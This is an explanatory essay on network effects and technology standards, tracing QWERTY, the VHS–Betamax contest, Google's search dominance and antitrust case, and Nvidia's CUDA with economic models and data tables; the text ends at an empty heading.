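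They also argued that such errors should be rare because someone can profit by correcting them. The owner of a better technology can subsidise early users and make the money back later. Dvorak owned a patent on his layout and promoted it for decades with very little success. This is some evidence that his layout had no large advantage, but a lone inventor may not have had the money to overcome QWERTY's existing base of typists and machines.

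### David's reply

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the QWERTY story, which was to illustrate how history can select one of several possible outcomes. That can happen even if all the outcomes are equally efficient, so showing that QWERTY is a good keyboard would not refute path dependence.

David also objected to the critics' assumption that a market outcome is efficient until someone proves otherwise. Standard economic theory does not support this assumption when there are network effects or people have to learn a skill. David therefore thought those who call QWERTY efficient should have to prove it.

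This is a reasonable argument against assuming that markets always choose well. But David had called QWERTY "the wrong system" in the 1985 paper, and that claim needs evidence. In his reply, he declined to argue over the typing experiments and said QWERTY had received too much attention.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this kind of test circular, because it assumes that someone would already have fixed any mistake the market had made. His objection is strong for a network such as the telephone, where a company gains nothing by switching alone. It is weaker for typing, because a large employer could retrain its own staff without waiting for anyone else. The main obstacle would be staff turnover.

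Computers have since made it even easier to switch alone, because most people can change their keyboard layout in software. Almost everyone still uses QWERTY, and Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence that alternatives offer at most a small improvement. QWERTY's continued use shows that few people think switching is worth the trouble. But because most of them already know QWERTY, it is much weaker evidence about which layout would be best for someone who has never typed.

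David's most useful point may be that comparing keyboards today leaves out the losses people have already suffered. A layout could have slowed typists on manual machines for decades but make little difference on a modern computer. David did not attempt to measure the total loss, which would require comparing layouts on each generation of machines and adding up the differences.

### A deliberate design

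In 1877, Sholes was worrying in his correspondence about how much speed a machine would lose if each letter took a twelfth of a second longer. His correspondence casts doubt on some accounts that treat QWERTY as almost arbitrary, or as an attempt to slow typists down.

Neil Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) argues that Sholes reduced jamming by giving letters neighbours that they rarely appear beside in English, such as F and V. The typewriter had 44 typebars for letters, numbers and punctuation, so some letters had to sit next to each other. On a Remington model from 1896, 16 letters sat in one unbroken run.

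To test this, Kay counted how often neighbouring letters occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*, and then repeated the count with other layouts on the same machine:

| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | Once every 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | Once every 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | Once every 14 words |

QWERTY was clearly the best of these layouts for Sholes's machine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dvorak, which came 60 years later and was not designed for that mechanism, but it shows that QWERTY had technical merit when it was new. Kay also found that the French, German and Italian versions moved a few letters in ways that suited each language's spelling.

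Galbraith and Kay go further and describe QWERTY as part of a strategy for protecting intellectual property. They reason that Sholes couldn't patent the idea of placing rarely paired letters together, because US law did not allow patents on abstract principles, and that patenting the layout would have meant explaining why it worked. Instead, Sholes included a drawing of the layout in a patent granted in 1878 but made no claim to it. This prevented anyone else from patenting the layout, while the principle behind it stayed secret.

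The evidence for this strategy is thin. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters and other documents and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They interpret this as a sign of secrecy. But they also say that the layout would have seemed like one technical fix among many, which would explain the scarcity of references just as well.

Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident of history nor a true case of path dependence. Kay's results refute the idea that the layout was arbitrary, but David had also described it as an attempt to prevent jamming. David used "historical accident" to mean that the reasons for the original choice had nothing to do with the qualities that mattered later. Sholes wanted to prevent jams in a machine that disappeared long ago. A design can solve one problem very well and still become the standard for another partly because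 it came first.

### Why the standard did not keep Remington ahead

QWERTY has been the standard for about 130 years, and nobody has shown convincingly that it is much worse than the alternatives. Its survival is therefore good evidence that a standard can last a long time, but not that markets get stuck with bad ones.

QWERTY's survival did very little for the people who introduced it. Sholes sold his rights for a fixed sum in 1873. Densmore kept a financial interest in the typewriter's success, but the layout soon passed into the public domain. Even if Sholes had patented it in 1878, the 17-year patent would have expired in 1895, around when QWERTY became the standard.

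Remington was not much better off. A typist trained on a Remington would have to retrain to use a different layout, but could use any other company's QWERTY machine without learning anything new. Because manufacturers could adopt QWERTY cheaply, typists' skills locked the industry into the layout but gave typists no reason to stay with Remington.

Remington was then slow to respond when the technology changed. Typewriters that let typists see what they were typing went on sale in 1895 and 1896 and were the dominant design from about 1900, but Remington kept making the older kind until 1915. Its rivals' new machines also used the QWERTY layout.

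Remington could neither stop rivals from using the layout nor charge them for it, so the standard could not protect its lead.

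## VHS against Betamax: how a later entrant won a standards war

Sony and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) each owned a format for recording television at home, whereas QWERTY soon had no owner. Sony's Betamax went on sale in Japan in April 1975, and JVC followed in October 1976 with VHS, short for Video Home System. Both used half-inch tape, but neither machine could play the other's cassettes. Sony had sold more than 100,000 machines by the time VHS appeared, according to NYU Stern's teaching case *Betamax and VHS* (2002). VHS still overtook Betamax within about two years.

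### From head start to surrender

Philips brought out a home video recorder in 1972, before Sony did, but Sony's Betamax was the first that was compact, reliable and easy to use. The production figures below come from *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), a detailed history of the contest. "Beta" means the format used by Betamax and by the machines of Sony's allies.

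| Year | Beta machines made (thousands) | VHS machines made (thousands) | VHS share of the year's production | VHS share of all machines made so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% | 36% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% | 42% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% | 52% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% | 56% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% | 61% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 68% | 65% |
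| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% | 68% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 75% | 70% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% | 74% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92% | 80% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% | 84% |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 98% | 87% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% | 89% |

VHS took the lead in 1978, but Beta did not look like a failing product for several more years. Its makers produced ten times as many machines in 1984 as in 1978, even as their market share halved. Beta collapsed after Zenith, the leading American television brand, switched to VHS in 1984. Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988.

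VHS and Beta manufacturers had made about 2.5 million machines by the end of 1978 and about 240 million ten years later. VHS overtook Beta when manufacturers had made only about 1% of that later total, so Sony's existing customers were a tiny part of the eventual market.

### How VHS got ahead

Betamax's main weakness was that a cassette held only one hour. RCA, a large American television maker, had tested 200 of its own recorders with customers in early 1974 and concluded that people needed at least two hours. When Sony demonstrated the Betamax that September, RCA abandoned its own design but declined to adopt Sony's. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, also doubted that one hour was enough.

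JVC designed VHS to record for two hours. Sony matched this in March 1977, but its two-hour machine was not compatible with the one-hour Betamax, so Sony lost some of the benefit of its early sales. By then RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole American football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem, and in two months they doubled VHS's playing time to four hours by slowing the tape and halving the width of each recorded track. JVC's staff objected to the loss of picture quality, but RCA signed a contract. Sony did not offer more than four hours until March 1979.

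Sony also handled potential allies badly. It started preparing its factory before asking other companies to adopt the format, which left little room to change the design. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still revising the machine and mainly wanted Matsushita as a partner. Hitachi also needed another company to build its recorders at first, and Sony was unwilling to do that.

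JVC was much smaller than Sony and needed help. It offered partners finished machines to sell under their own names, help with manufacturing and a say in how the format developed. By early 1977, Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi had joined JVC, while Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith had joined Sony. JVC then signed up most of the European brands that were not committed to Philips. By 1984, the VHS group had 40 companies and the Beta group had about a dozen. "We didn't put enough effort into making a family," Sony's Akio Morita later said, according to NYU Stern.

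Licensing VHS helped JVC because all VHS recorders used the same tapes, so a recorder sold by Hitachi made JVC's recorders more valuable too. Companies can also succeed with a standard they keep proprietary, as Nvidia has with CUDA, its software for AI computing, but JVC was too small to supply a world market alone.

The alliances did not give VHS an overwhelming advantage at first. Among the world's ten largest consumer electronics companies, those backing VHS sold 26.6% of all colour televisions in 1976 and those backing Beta sold 25.8%. The groups differed more in manufacturing capacity. In 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 recorders a month and the Beta group 65,000. Matsushita alone could make 100,000, partly because it had learned to mass-produce recorders while making earlier models that failed.

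Matsushita's scale also helped it charge less. In 1977 Zenith paid Sony $100 more per recorder than RCA paid Matsushita. RCA cut its retail price that August, and Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match it. Several other American brands, including GE and Magnavox, joined the VHS group that year because they expected RCA's choice to become the American standard.

### How film rental widened the gap

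In the late 1970s, how many other people used the same format did not matter much to most video recorder owners. They mainly recorded programmes to watch later, and shops sold blank tapes for both formats. Three-quarters of American owners had never bought a prerecorded tape.

Film rental changed this by creating an indirect network effect, in which a product gains users, other companies supply more goods that work with it, such as films for a recorder or software for a computer, and these goods make the product more valuable.

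RCA began building up the supply of VHS films in 1978, when it gave buyers two free cassettes from Magnetic Video, the first company to sell feature films on tape. Most of Magnetic Video's growth soon came from VHS, and the company expanded until it could make 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. By one estimate, VHS brought in 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980, when it accounted for 66% of recorder production.

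A modest lead in recorders can become a much larger lead in the films available to rent. Suppose a rental shop has 1,000 customers, 660 with VHS recorders and 340 with Beta, and must rent out a tape 20 times to cover its cost. If one customer in ten wants to see a film, the shop can expect 66 rentals on VHS and 34 on Beta, so it stocks both. If only one in 25 wants to see it, the shop can expect about 26 rentals on VHS and 14 on Beta, so it stocks only VHS. Beta owners can therefore rent only the more popular films. This gives the next person to buy a recorder a good reason to choose VHS, which makes even fewer Beta tapes worth stocking.

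Sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Over roughly the same period, VHS's share of recorder production rose from 72% to 96%. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won even without film rental, but that Beta might then have survived as a second format.

### Why buyers' expectations matter

People buying a recorder in 1980 had to consider which films they would be able to rent several years later, and this depended on what other people bought. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled this kind of choice. In their model, what a buyer gains from a product is:

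r + v(yᵉ) − p

Here r is what the product is worth to the buyer without a network, yᵉ is the number of users the buyer expects the product's network to have, v(yᵉ) is the value of a network that size, and p is the price. A buyer chooses the product with the highest total, or buys nothing if every total is negative. Compatible products share a network, so all VHS recorders belong to one network, whichever company made them.

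Suppose ten million people will each buy a recorder. They all value a Beta machine at $500 on its own and a VHS machine at $450. Both cost $400, and every million users a format is expected to have adds $20 to its value. (In Katz and Shapiro's model the products are equally good and additional users add less and less value, but fixed amounts make the arithmetic easier.)

| What everyone expects | Gain from buying Beta | Gain from buying VHS | What everyone buys |
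|---|---|---|---|
| All ten million will choose Beta | 500 + 200 − 400 = $300 | 450 + 0 − 400 = $50 | Beta |
| All ten million will choose VHS | 500 + 0 − 400 = $100 | 450 + 200 − 400 = $250 | VHS |

Whichever format people expect to win does win, so nobody has reason to regret their choice. Yet everyone gains $50 less if VHS wins.

A head start does not necessarily help. If a million people already own Beta machines but the other nine million buyers expect one another to choose VHS, Beta offers each of them 500 + 20 − 400 = $120 and VHS offers 450 + 180 − 400 = $230, so they all choose VHS. Such expectations could not tip the market to VHS only if Beta already had more than 3.75 million users, or 37.5% of the eventual market. Sony's actual head start was about 0.04% of the recorders the two camps had made by 1988.

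A market tips when one product's lead becomes large enough to draw in most of the remaining buyers. An early product benefits if it is still ahead at that point, or if people expect it to be. In home video, the network effect became strong only when film rental took off in the 1980s, and by then VHS was ahead. The same effect would have favoured Betamax if it had kept its lead for a few more years.

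Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) models companies that decide one after another whether to adopt a new standard. If they all prefer the new standard and know this about one another, they all switch. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for someone else to go first, and the old standard can survive even if they would all rather switch, an outcome Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. RCA's public commitment to VHS probably reduced this uncertainty for the American companies that followed it.

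### Could Sony have won?

Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated that the network advantage of VHS explained at least 70.3% to 86.8% of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Beta sales in the United States from 1981 to 1988, depending on the year.

Suppose VHS outsells Beta by four to one, roughly the ratio in worldwide production in 1984. If the network advantage accounts for 70.3% of the logarithm of that ratio, the ratio without it would be 4^0.297, or about 1.5 to one. At 86.8%, it would be about 1.2 to one. VHS would still have been ahead, but the two formats could easily have shared the market. In the early 1980s, the network advantage came mainly from buyers' expectation that VHS would grow faster, and less from the number of machines already in use.

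Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, also found a significant network effect and estimated that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively early on.

This is plausible, but Sony could build only 45,000 machines a month in 1978, less than half as many as Matsushita, so it would have needed much larger factories or the partners it had turned away. Matsushita and RCA might also have cut their prices further in response.

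It is less clear when Sony's last chance passed. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the contest and found no number of VHS users beyond which Beta could not recover. Sony's actual countermoves only temporarily interrupted the trend towards VHS, but a large enough advantage in its offer to buyers could have reversed it. The advantage needed depended on how far Beta trailed in existing users and on what buyers expected. As in Arthur's model of adoption, a recovery would have remained possible for a long time but become increasingly expensive.

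### The case that VHS won on merit

Liebowitz and Margolis, who disputed the standard account of QWERTY, also deny that the market made a mistake in choosing VHS. In their view, people chose it for its longer recording time. Its larger cassette held more tape, so it ran longer than Beta at any given tape speed. They also point out that VHS overtook Beta separately in the United States, Europe and Japan, which would be surprising if luck had decided the result.

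The evidence that Beta had the better picture is weak, although many people remember it that way. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four reviews in *Consumer Reports*. Two rated the VHS picture higher, one rated Beta higher and one found no difference. Cusumano and colleagues think Beta may have had a slightly better picture. They conclude that neither format was ahead for long in features, price or picture quality, although Sony introduced most of the new features first.

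Playing time probably explains much of VHS's early lead, since it helped win over RCA, but it seems less able to explain how completely Beta lost. Beta could record for 4.5 hours from March 1979, and VHS for six hours from that August. Yet Beta's share of production fell from 39% in 1979 to 8% in 1985. An extra hour and a half probably would not have mattered to so many people if both formats had offered the same films. Most likely, VHS had a modest advantage at the right time, and network effects made its lead much larger.

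JVC did not profit much from this, because sharing the technology so widely had left it with many competitors. It made only 17% of all recorders in 1984, while Matsushita made 25%.

### How DVD and streaming ended the dominance of VHS

The network that had protected VHS against Betamax, a very similar format, did not stop the clearly better DVD from replacing it. DVDs, which reached the American market in 1997, had a sharper picture and never needed rewinding. Households could connect a DVD player to the same television as their video recorder, so they did not have to give up their tapes. People who mostly rented films had few tapes to replace.

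DVD players still needed films, and the same feedback between player adoption and film supply that had helped VHS now worked against it. *Network Effects in Technology Adoption* (Karaca-Mandic, 2003) modelled both consumers' adoption of DVD players and film studios' supply of films on disc. Studios could release the same film on both tape and disc while people were switching. By 2003, Americans were renting more DVDs than VHS tapes.

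As chain stores replaced their tapes with DVDs, an Independent Institute commentary argued that Microsoft's Windows was no safer from competition than VHS had been. The comparison is imperfect because people could keep their video recorders when they bought DVD players, but someone who leaves Windows may lose programs they rely on.

Streaming then removed the need for a special player. In 2007 Netflix, which had started by posting DVDs to customers, began streaming films that people could watch on a computer they already owned. Funai, a Japanese company that had belonged to the VHS group since the early 1980s, was the last known manufacturer of video recorders when it stopped making them in 2016.

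## Web search: how Google overtook the pioneers and then stayed ahead

Changing search engines is free and only requires typing a different address, whereas moving from VHS to DVD meant buying a new player. In the late 1990s this ease of switching helped Google overtake several older search engines within a few years. Google has led the market since 2003 and handles about 90% of web searches worldwide, even though the same ease of switching should have made it easy to overtake.

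### How Google passed the pioneers

Vaheesan (2026) recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were all popular when Google arrived. Google won their users with a clean page and better results. No company dominated the market at the time. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, a 2001 study, put the combined share of the four largest search engines at 58% and the market's concentration index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, at 1,183. Eight or nine companies of equal size would give about the same figure, whereas a single company with 90% of the market would give at least 8,100.

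Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s, sorted websites into categories by hand, according to Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* Google instead used an algorithm called PageRank, which ranked pages by the links between them. In simplified form:

score of a page = the sum, over all pages linking to it, of (the linking page's score / the number of links on that page)

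A page with a score of 6 and three links adds 2 to the score of each page it links to. A page's owner could repeat a word hundreds of times to match more searches, but could not easily persuade well-regarded sites to link to the page.

Links between web pages are public, so Google could collect them before it had many users. The older companies' larger numbers of users did not give them better information about links. Those users could also switch easily, because they had no files to move and no new skill to learn, and a search engine was useful to them even if their friends didn't use it.

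Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 75% of the browser market, and its default home page was either Microsoft's MSN site or a page that linked to it. More than 60% of users never changed their home page. Google still overtook MSN's search engine, which suggests that a default gives limited protection when a rival is clearly better and easy to reach.

### Learning from queries and clicks

In 2001 Google began using records of which results people clicked. A search engine with more users could now learn from more clicks, and its better results might attract still more users. Klein and colleagues credit this change with making Google the market leader. The strength of such a feedback loop depends on how much each additional search improves the results.

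For common queries, the improvement from more data soon becomes very small. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tracked queries that were new to the records of two large search engines. For those that collected 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year, ranking quality improved by about 2% to 3%, and most quickly at the start. Data from similar older queries also helped, so a search engine did not have to learn about every new query from scratch.

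In April 2020, Klein and colleagues ran a more direct test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only the number of past clicks the algorithm could use. If ten people had clicked a result, for example, the algorithm counted five clicks in the 50% condition, one in the 10% condition and none in the 1% condition. Nearly 600 people then rated the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

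For popular queries, about 20% of Cliqz's data was enough to reach its best quality, which was similar to Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz was much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data. People made each of these rare queries only about once a week, but together they accounted for 74% of searches. A small search engine can therefore match Google on the most popular queries and still give worse results for most searches. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

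Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) found that a smaller search engine in China also depended on the market leader's data, which it used to suggest queries as people typed. In an experiment they ran with the company on more than 2.3 million users, removing access to that data reduced clicks on the suggestions by 4.6%.

Counting searches may also understate a large search engine's advantage. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo's records to show that more data about each user made learning across users more efficient. A company that sees many searches by the same person may therefore learn more from each search than one that sees the same number of searches spread over more people.

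But Microsoft's Bing is much larger than Cliqz, so it has less to gain from more data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used Bing's records to follow almost 44,000 new queries for a year. The share of searches in which people clicked the top result rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of past searches doubled. The paper estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

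Bing had about 11% of the US desktop market, so the combined data would be about nine times its own, or slightly more than three doublings. Each doubling would therefore add about 0.4 percentage points. User data seems to be a serious barrier for a new search engine but a weak explanation for Google's lead over Bing.

### Paying people to try Bing

To find out what else kept people with Google, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded each person's searches for about two months, and 1,461 people stayed in the study and met its conditions. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

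The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. They asked one group which search engine it wanted as its default and showed it how to make the change. They offered members of another group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose. They offered a third group $10 to make Bing the default for two days and did not remind its members to change back afterwards.

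| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches at first | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|
| No change to search settings | About 1% | About 1% |
| Choose a default | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then choose a default | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later choice | 73% | 40% |

Choosing a default search engine made almost no difference, so few Google users were stuck with one they disliked. But many preferred Google only weakly. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31% during that period. Others had a strong preference for Google, since Bing's share reached only 64% with an offer of $10 and 74% with $25.

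Trying Bing changed many people's minds. Of those paid to switch for two weeks, 33% kept it when the payments ended. In a later survey of people who had kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Economists call such a product an experience good because people have to use it to judge its quality.

Before the experiment, 61% of participants rated Google "a lot better" than Bing. Klein and colleagues' raters, who could not see the brands, found a much smaller difference. The two studies were done in different countries and years, but together they suggest that Google's advantage is smaller than its reputation implies.

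The two-day group shows the effect of inattention. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted the offer were still using Bing. Asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of the market. In the model, a fraction φ of people never change their default. A fraction S of the others would choose Bing. The cost of switching turned out to be less than one cent, so Bing's share among users of Google's Chrome browser is approximately:

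with Google as the default: (1 − φ) × S

with Bing as the default: φ + (1 − φ) × S

An estimated 34% of users are inattentive and keep whichever search engine is the default. If everyone knew how good Bing was, about 18% of the attentive users would choose it. Bing's share would then be 12% with Google as the default (0.66 × 0.18) and 46% with Bing as the default (0.34 + 0.12). Its actual share among Chrome users was only about 1%, because most of them had never used Bing enough to correct their low opinion of it. Making Google the default therefore keeps inattentive users on Google and also stops attentive ones from finding out that they might like Bing.

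### Why sharing data might not help much

The same model gives estimates of what different policies would do to the whole US desktop market:

| Policy or change | Google's share | Estimated gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its data on searches and clicks | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome asks new users to choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
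| All browsers start with Bing for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| All browsers use Bing as the default | 50.1% | −$73 |
| Everyone pays attention and knows how good both are | 75.8% | +$6 |

Much of Google's lead comes from people preferring its product, since it would keep about three-quarters of the market even if everyone were attentive and well informed. Making Bing the permanent default would cut Google's share the most, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they like less.

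Sharing data does so little because it improves Bing only slightly and most Google users would not notice. As a rough test of how much quality matters, the experiment's extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page for half of the people offered $10. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, almost 12 times the improvement that Bing could expect from Google's data. Yet Bing's later market share fell by only about 3 points, though the true drop could have been anywhere from zero to 9.

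The feedback loop is correspondingly weak. When Allcott and colleagues allowed changes in market share to affect the quality of search results, the effects of the policies grew by only about 1%. A small lead would need far stronger feedback than this to grow into dominance without help.

This part of the analysis is the most speculative. It extrapolates from new queries to all queries and covers only data on searches and clicks. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder, and its participants were younger and better educated than the average American. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

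Klein and colleagues are more favourable to data sharing, which they call necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. Their results concern a small entrant and the Bing results an established rival, so both findings could be right. Better data might let a small search engine like Cliqz survive without taking many users from Google.

### How advertising revenue pays for the defaults

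Google spent about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google Search and Chrome, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Other contracts gave manufacturers and mobile networks a share of Google's advertising revenue, and some of these contracts prohibited them from installing or promoting a rival search engine. Google's exclusive agreements covered half of the US search market, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra.

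This creates a loop that depends more on money than on data. Being the default search engine brings Google more searches, the searches bring advertising revenue, and the revenue pays for the next default agreements. It also pays for data centres and the index of web pages, which a new company has to build before it has any customers.

Investors may refuse to fund a challenger even if it has a better idea. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which the leader's data lets it copy a rival's improvement more cheaply than the rival could develop it. Investors expect this and stay away, so the leader can innovate less. The model depends on data being very valuable, and the Bing estimates cast doubt on that. But Google's own experiments suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. If so, Google has to do less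 to keep its lead than Samsung did in memory chips.

Microsoft also had plenty of money, so money is only part of the explanation. Each default was probably worth more to Google, because Google already had most of the users and the best-known brand. Microsoft earns nothing when someone whose default is Bing switches to Google.

### The antitrust case

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with search results. Google had at first won the market lawfully with a better product, but it broke the law by protecting its position through agreements that made it the default search engine.

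The US District Court for the District of Columbia decided on remedies in September 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) prohibited exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. Google may still pay for defaults, but it can't make a payment conditional on keeping the default for more than a year. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and its data on users' searches and clicks, and sell them search results and adverts while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

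Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice of search engines. He also declined to ban payments for defaults, because losing the money could badly hurt the companies that receive it. Allcott and colleagues' results support his doubts about choice screens but give less reason to expect a large effect from data sharing. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as ready to reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover. He settled the details of the judgment in another *Memorandum Opinion* in December 2025.

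Both sides appealed. Google argued that competition on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want a ban on payments for default status, arguing that without one Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

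Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were still arguing about compliance. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond the judge's order.

The European Union has gone further on data, adopting binding rules in July 2026 that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Rivals can get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google wanted filters that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, but the EU rejected them (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The dispute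 matters because Cliqz most needed more data on rare queries.

### What chatbots have changed

Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. By September 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have looked up with a search engine. Mehta still found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines and that no existing rival had taken market share from Google.

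Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, but global search market shares hardly changed between May 2022 and September 2024, according to Klein and colleagues. This is more evidence that a better product is not enough to win market share when most people never try it.

Market share doesn't measure how many people have stopped using search engines for some questions, though. Suppose people make 100 searches, 90 of them on Google. If they move a tenth of their searches on each search engine to a chatbot, Google handles 81 of the remaining 90, which is still 90%. Chatbots could therefore do to Google what personal computers did to Digital Equipment Corporation, even if no other search engine gains on it.

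Chatbot developers also learn from their users, so a similar data loop could protect a leader in AI. The search evidence suggests that whether it would depends on which data rivals lack. Google's first ranking method used public links, and AI developers can likewise train models on a lot of public text. A large user base probably adds little for common questions, or for programming tasks where software can check the answer. It might add much more for unusual work inside companies, where outsiders can't see the task or whether the answer was useful.

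Even then, a data advantage would not necessarily grow. If quality rises with the logarithm of the data, as it did at Bing, the gap in quality depends only on the ratio between the leader's data and the follower's. A leader with nine times as much data would therefore keep the same lead as long as both datasets grew at the same percentage rate.

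## Nvidia's CUDA: a proprietary software standard in AI computing

Nvidia is the largest maker of the chips that train and run AI models. Most software for those chips depends on CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia owns, gives away and supports only on its own products. A company that moves its AI software to another maker's chips may therefore face months of programming.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for about 93% of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's in-house chips provided much of the rest.

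### What CUDA is

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small processors that can do the same calculation on different data at the same time. Video games need this to draw images. Neural networks need it too, because running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices.

CUDA includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. Nvidia's compiler turns a kernel into instructions for Nvidia's chips. Few people write kernels for common operations, because Nvidia supplies libraries of tuned ones, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for neural networks. Most AI researchers don't call these libraries directly. They write in PyTorch, a framework in which multiplying two matrices takes one line of code, and PyTorch passes the work to cuBLAS.

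Many engineers have also spent years learning to get the most out of Nvidia's hardware, and some of that knowledge doesn't transfer to other chips. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run their smallest units of work in groups of 32, while the data-centre GPUs of its main rival, AMD, use groups of 64. Code tuned for one group size may run poorly on the other.

The result is an indirect network effect like the one that film rental created for VHS. Developers write for CUDA because most customers have Nvidia chips, and their software gives the next customer a reason to buy Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't have to write and maintain all this software itself. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) found that outside developers maintain most of the CUDA code in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers.

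### How CUDA became the default for deep learning

Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, built a gaming computer from 32 graphics cards in the early 2000s and then developed a language for running general calculations on such cards. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and released CUDA in 2007. CUDA's early users simulated molecules, broke codes and modelled smoke and fire in games.

The graphics company ATI, which AMD bought in 2006, had a short-lived system similar to CUDA called Close to Metal. A later open alternative, OpenCL, worked on several companies' chips. Nvidia kept supporting CUDA on all its new GPUs, including gaming cards, so a student could learn it on a home computer.

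Nvidia benefited from this in 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers adopted their approach and tools. By 2015 Nvidia was focusing CUDA's development on machine learning.

Luck clearly played a part in CUDA's success, since Nvidia designed it years before anyone knew that deep learning would need it. QWERTY also became the standard for a skill, touch typing, that did not exist when Sholes designed the layout. But any typewriter maker could copy QWERTY cheaply, whereas a chipmaker that wants to run CUDA programs has to rebuild a large collection of software and keep up with Nvidia's changes.

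### Moving the code

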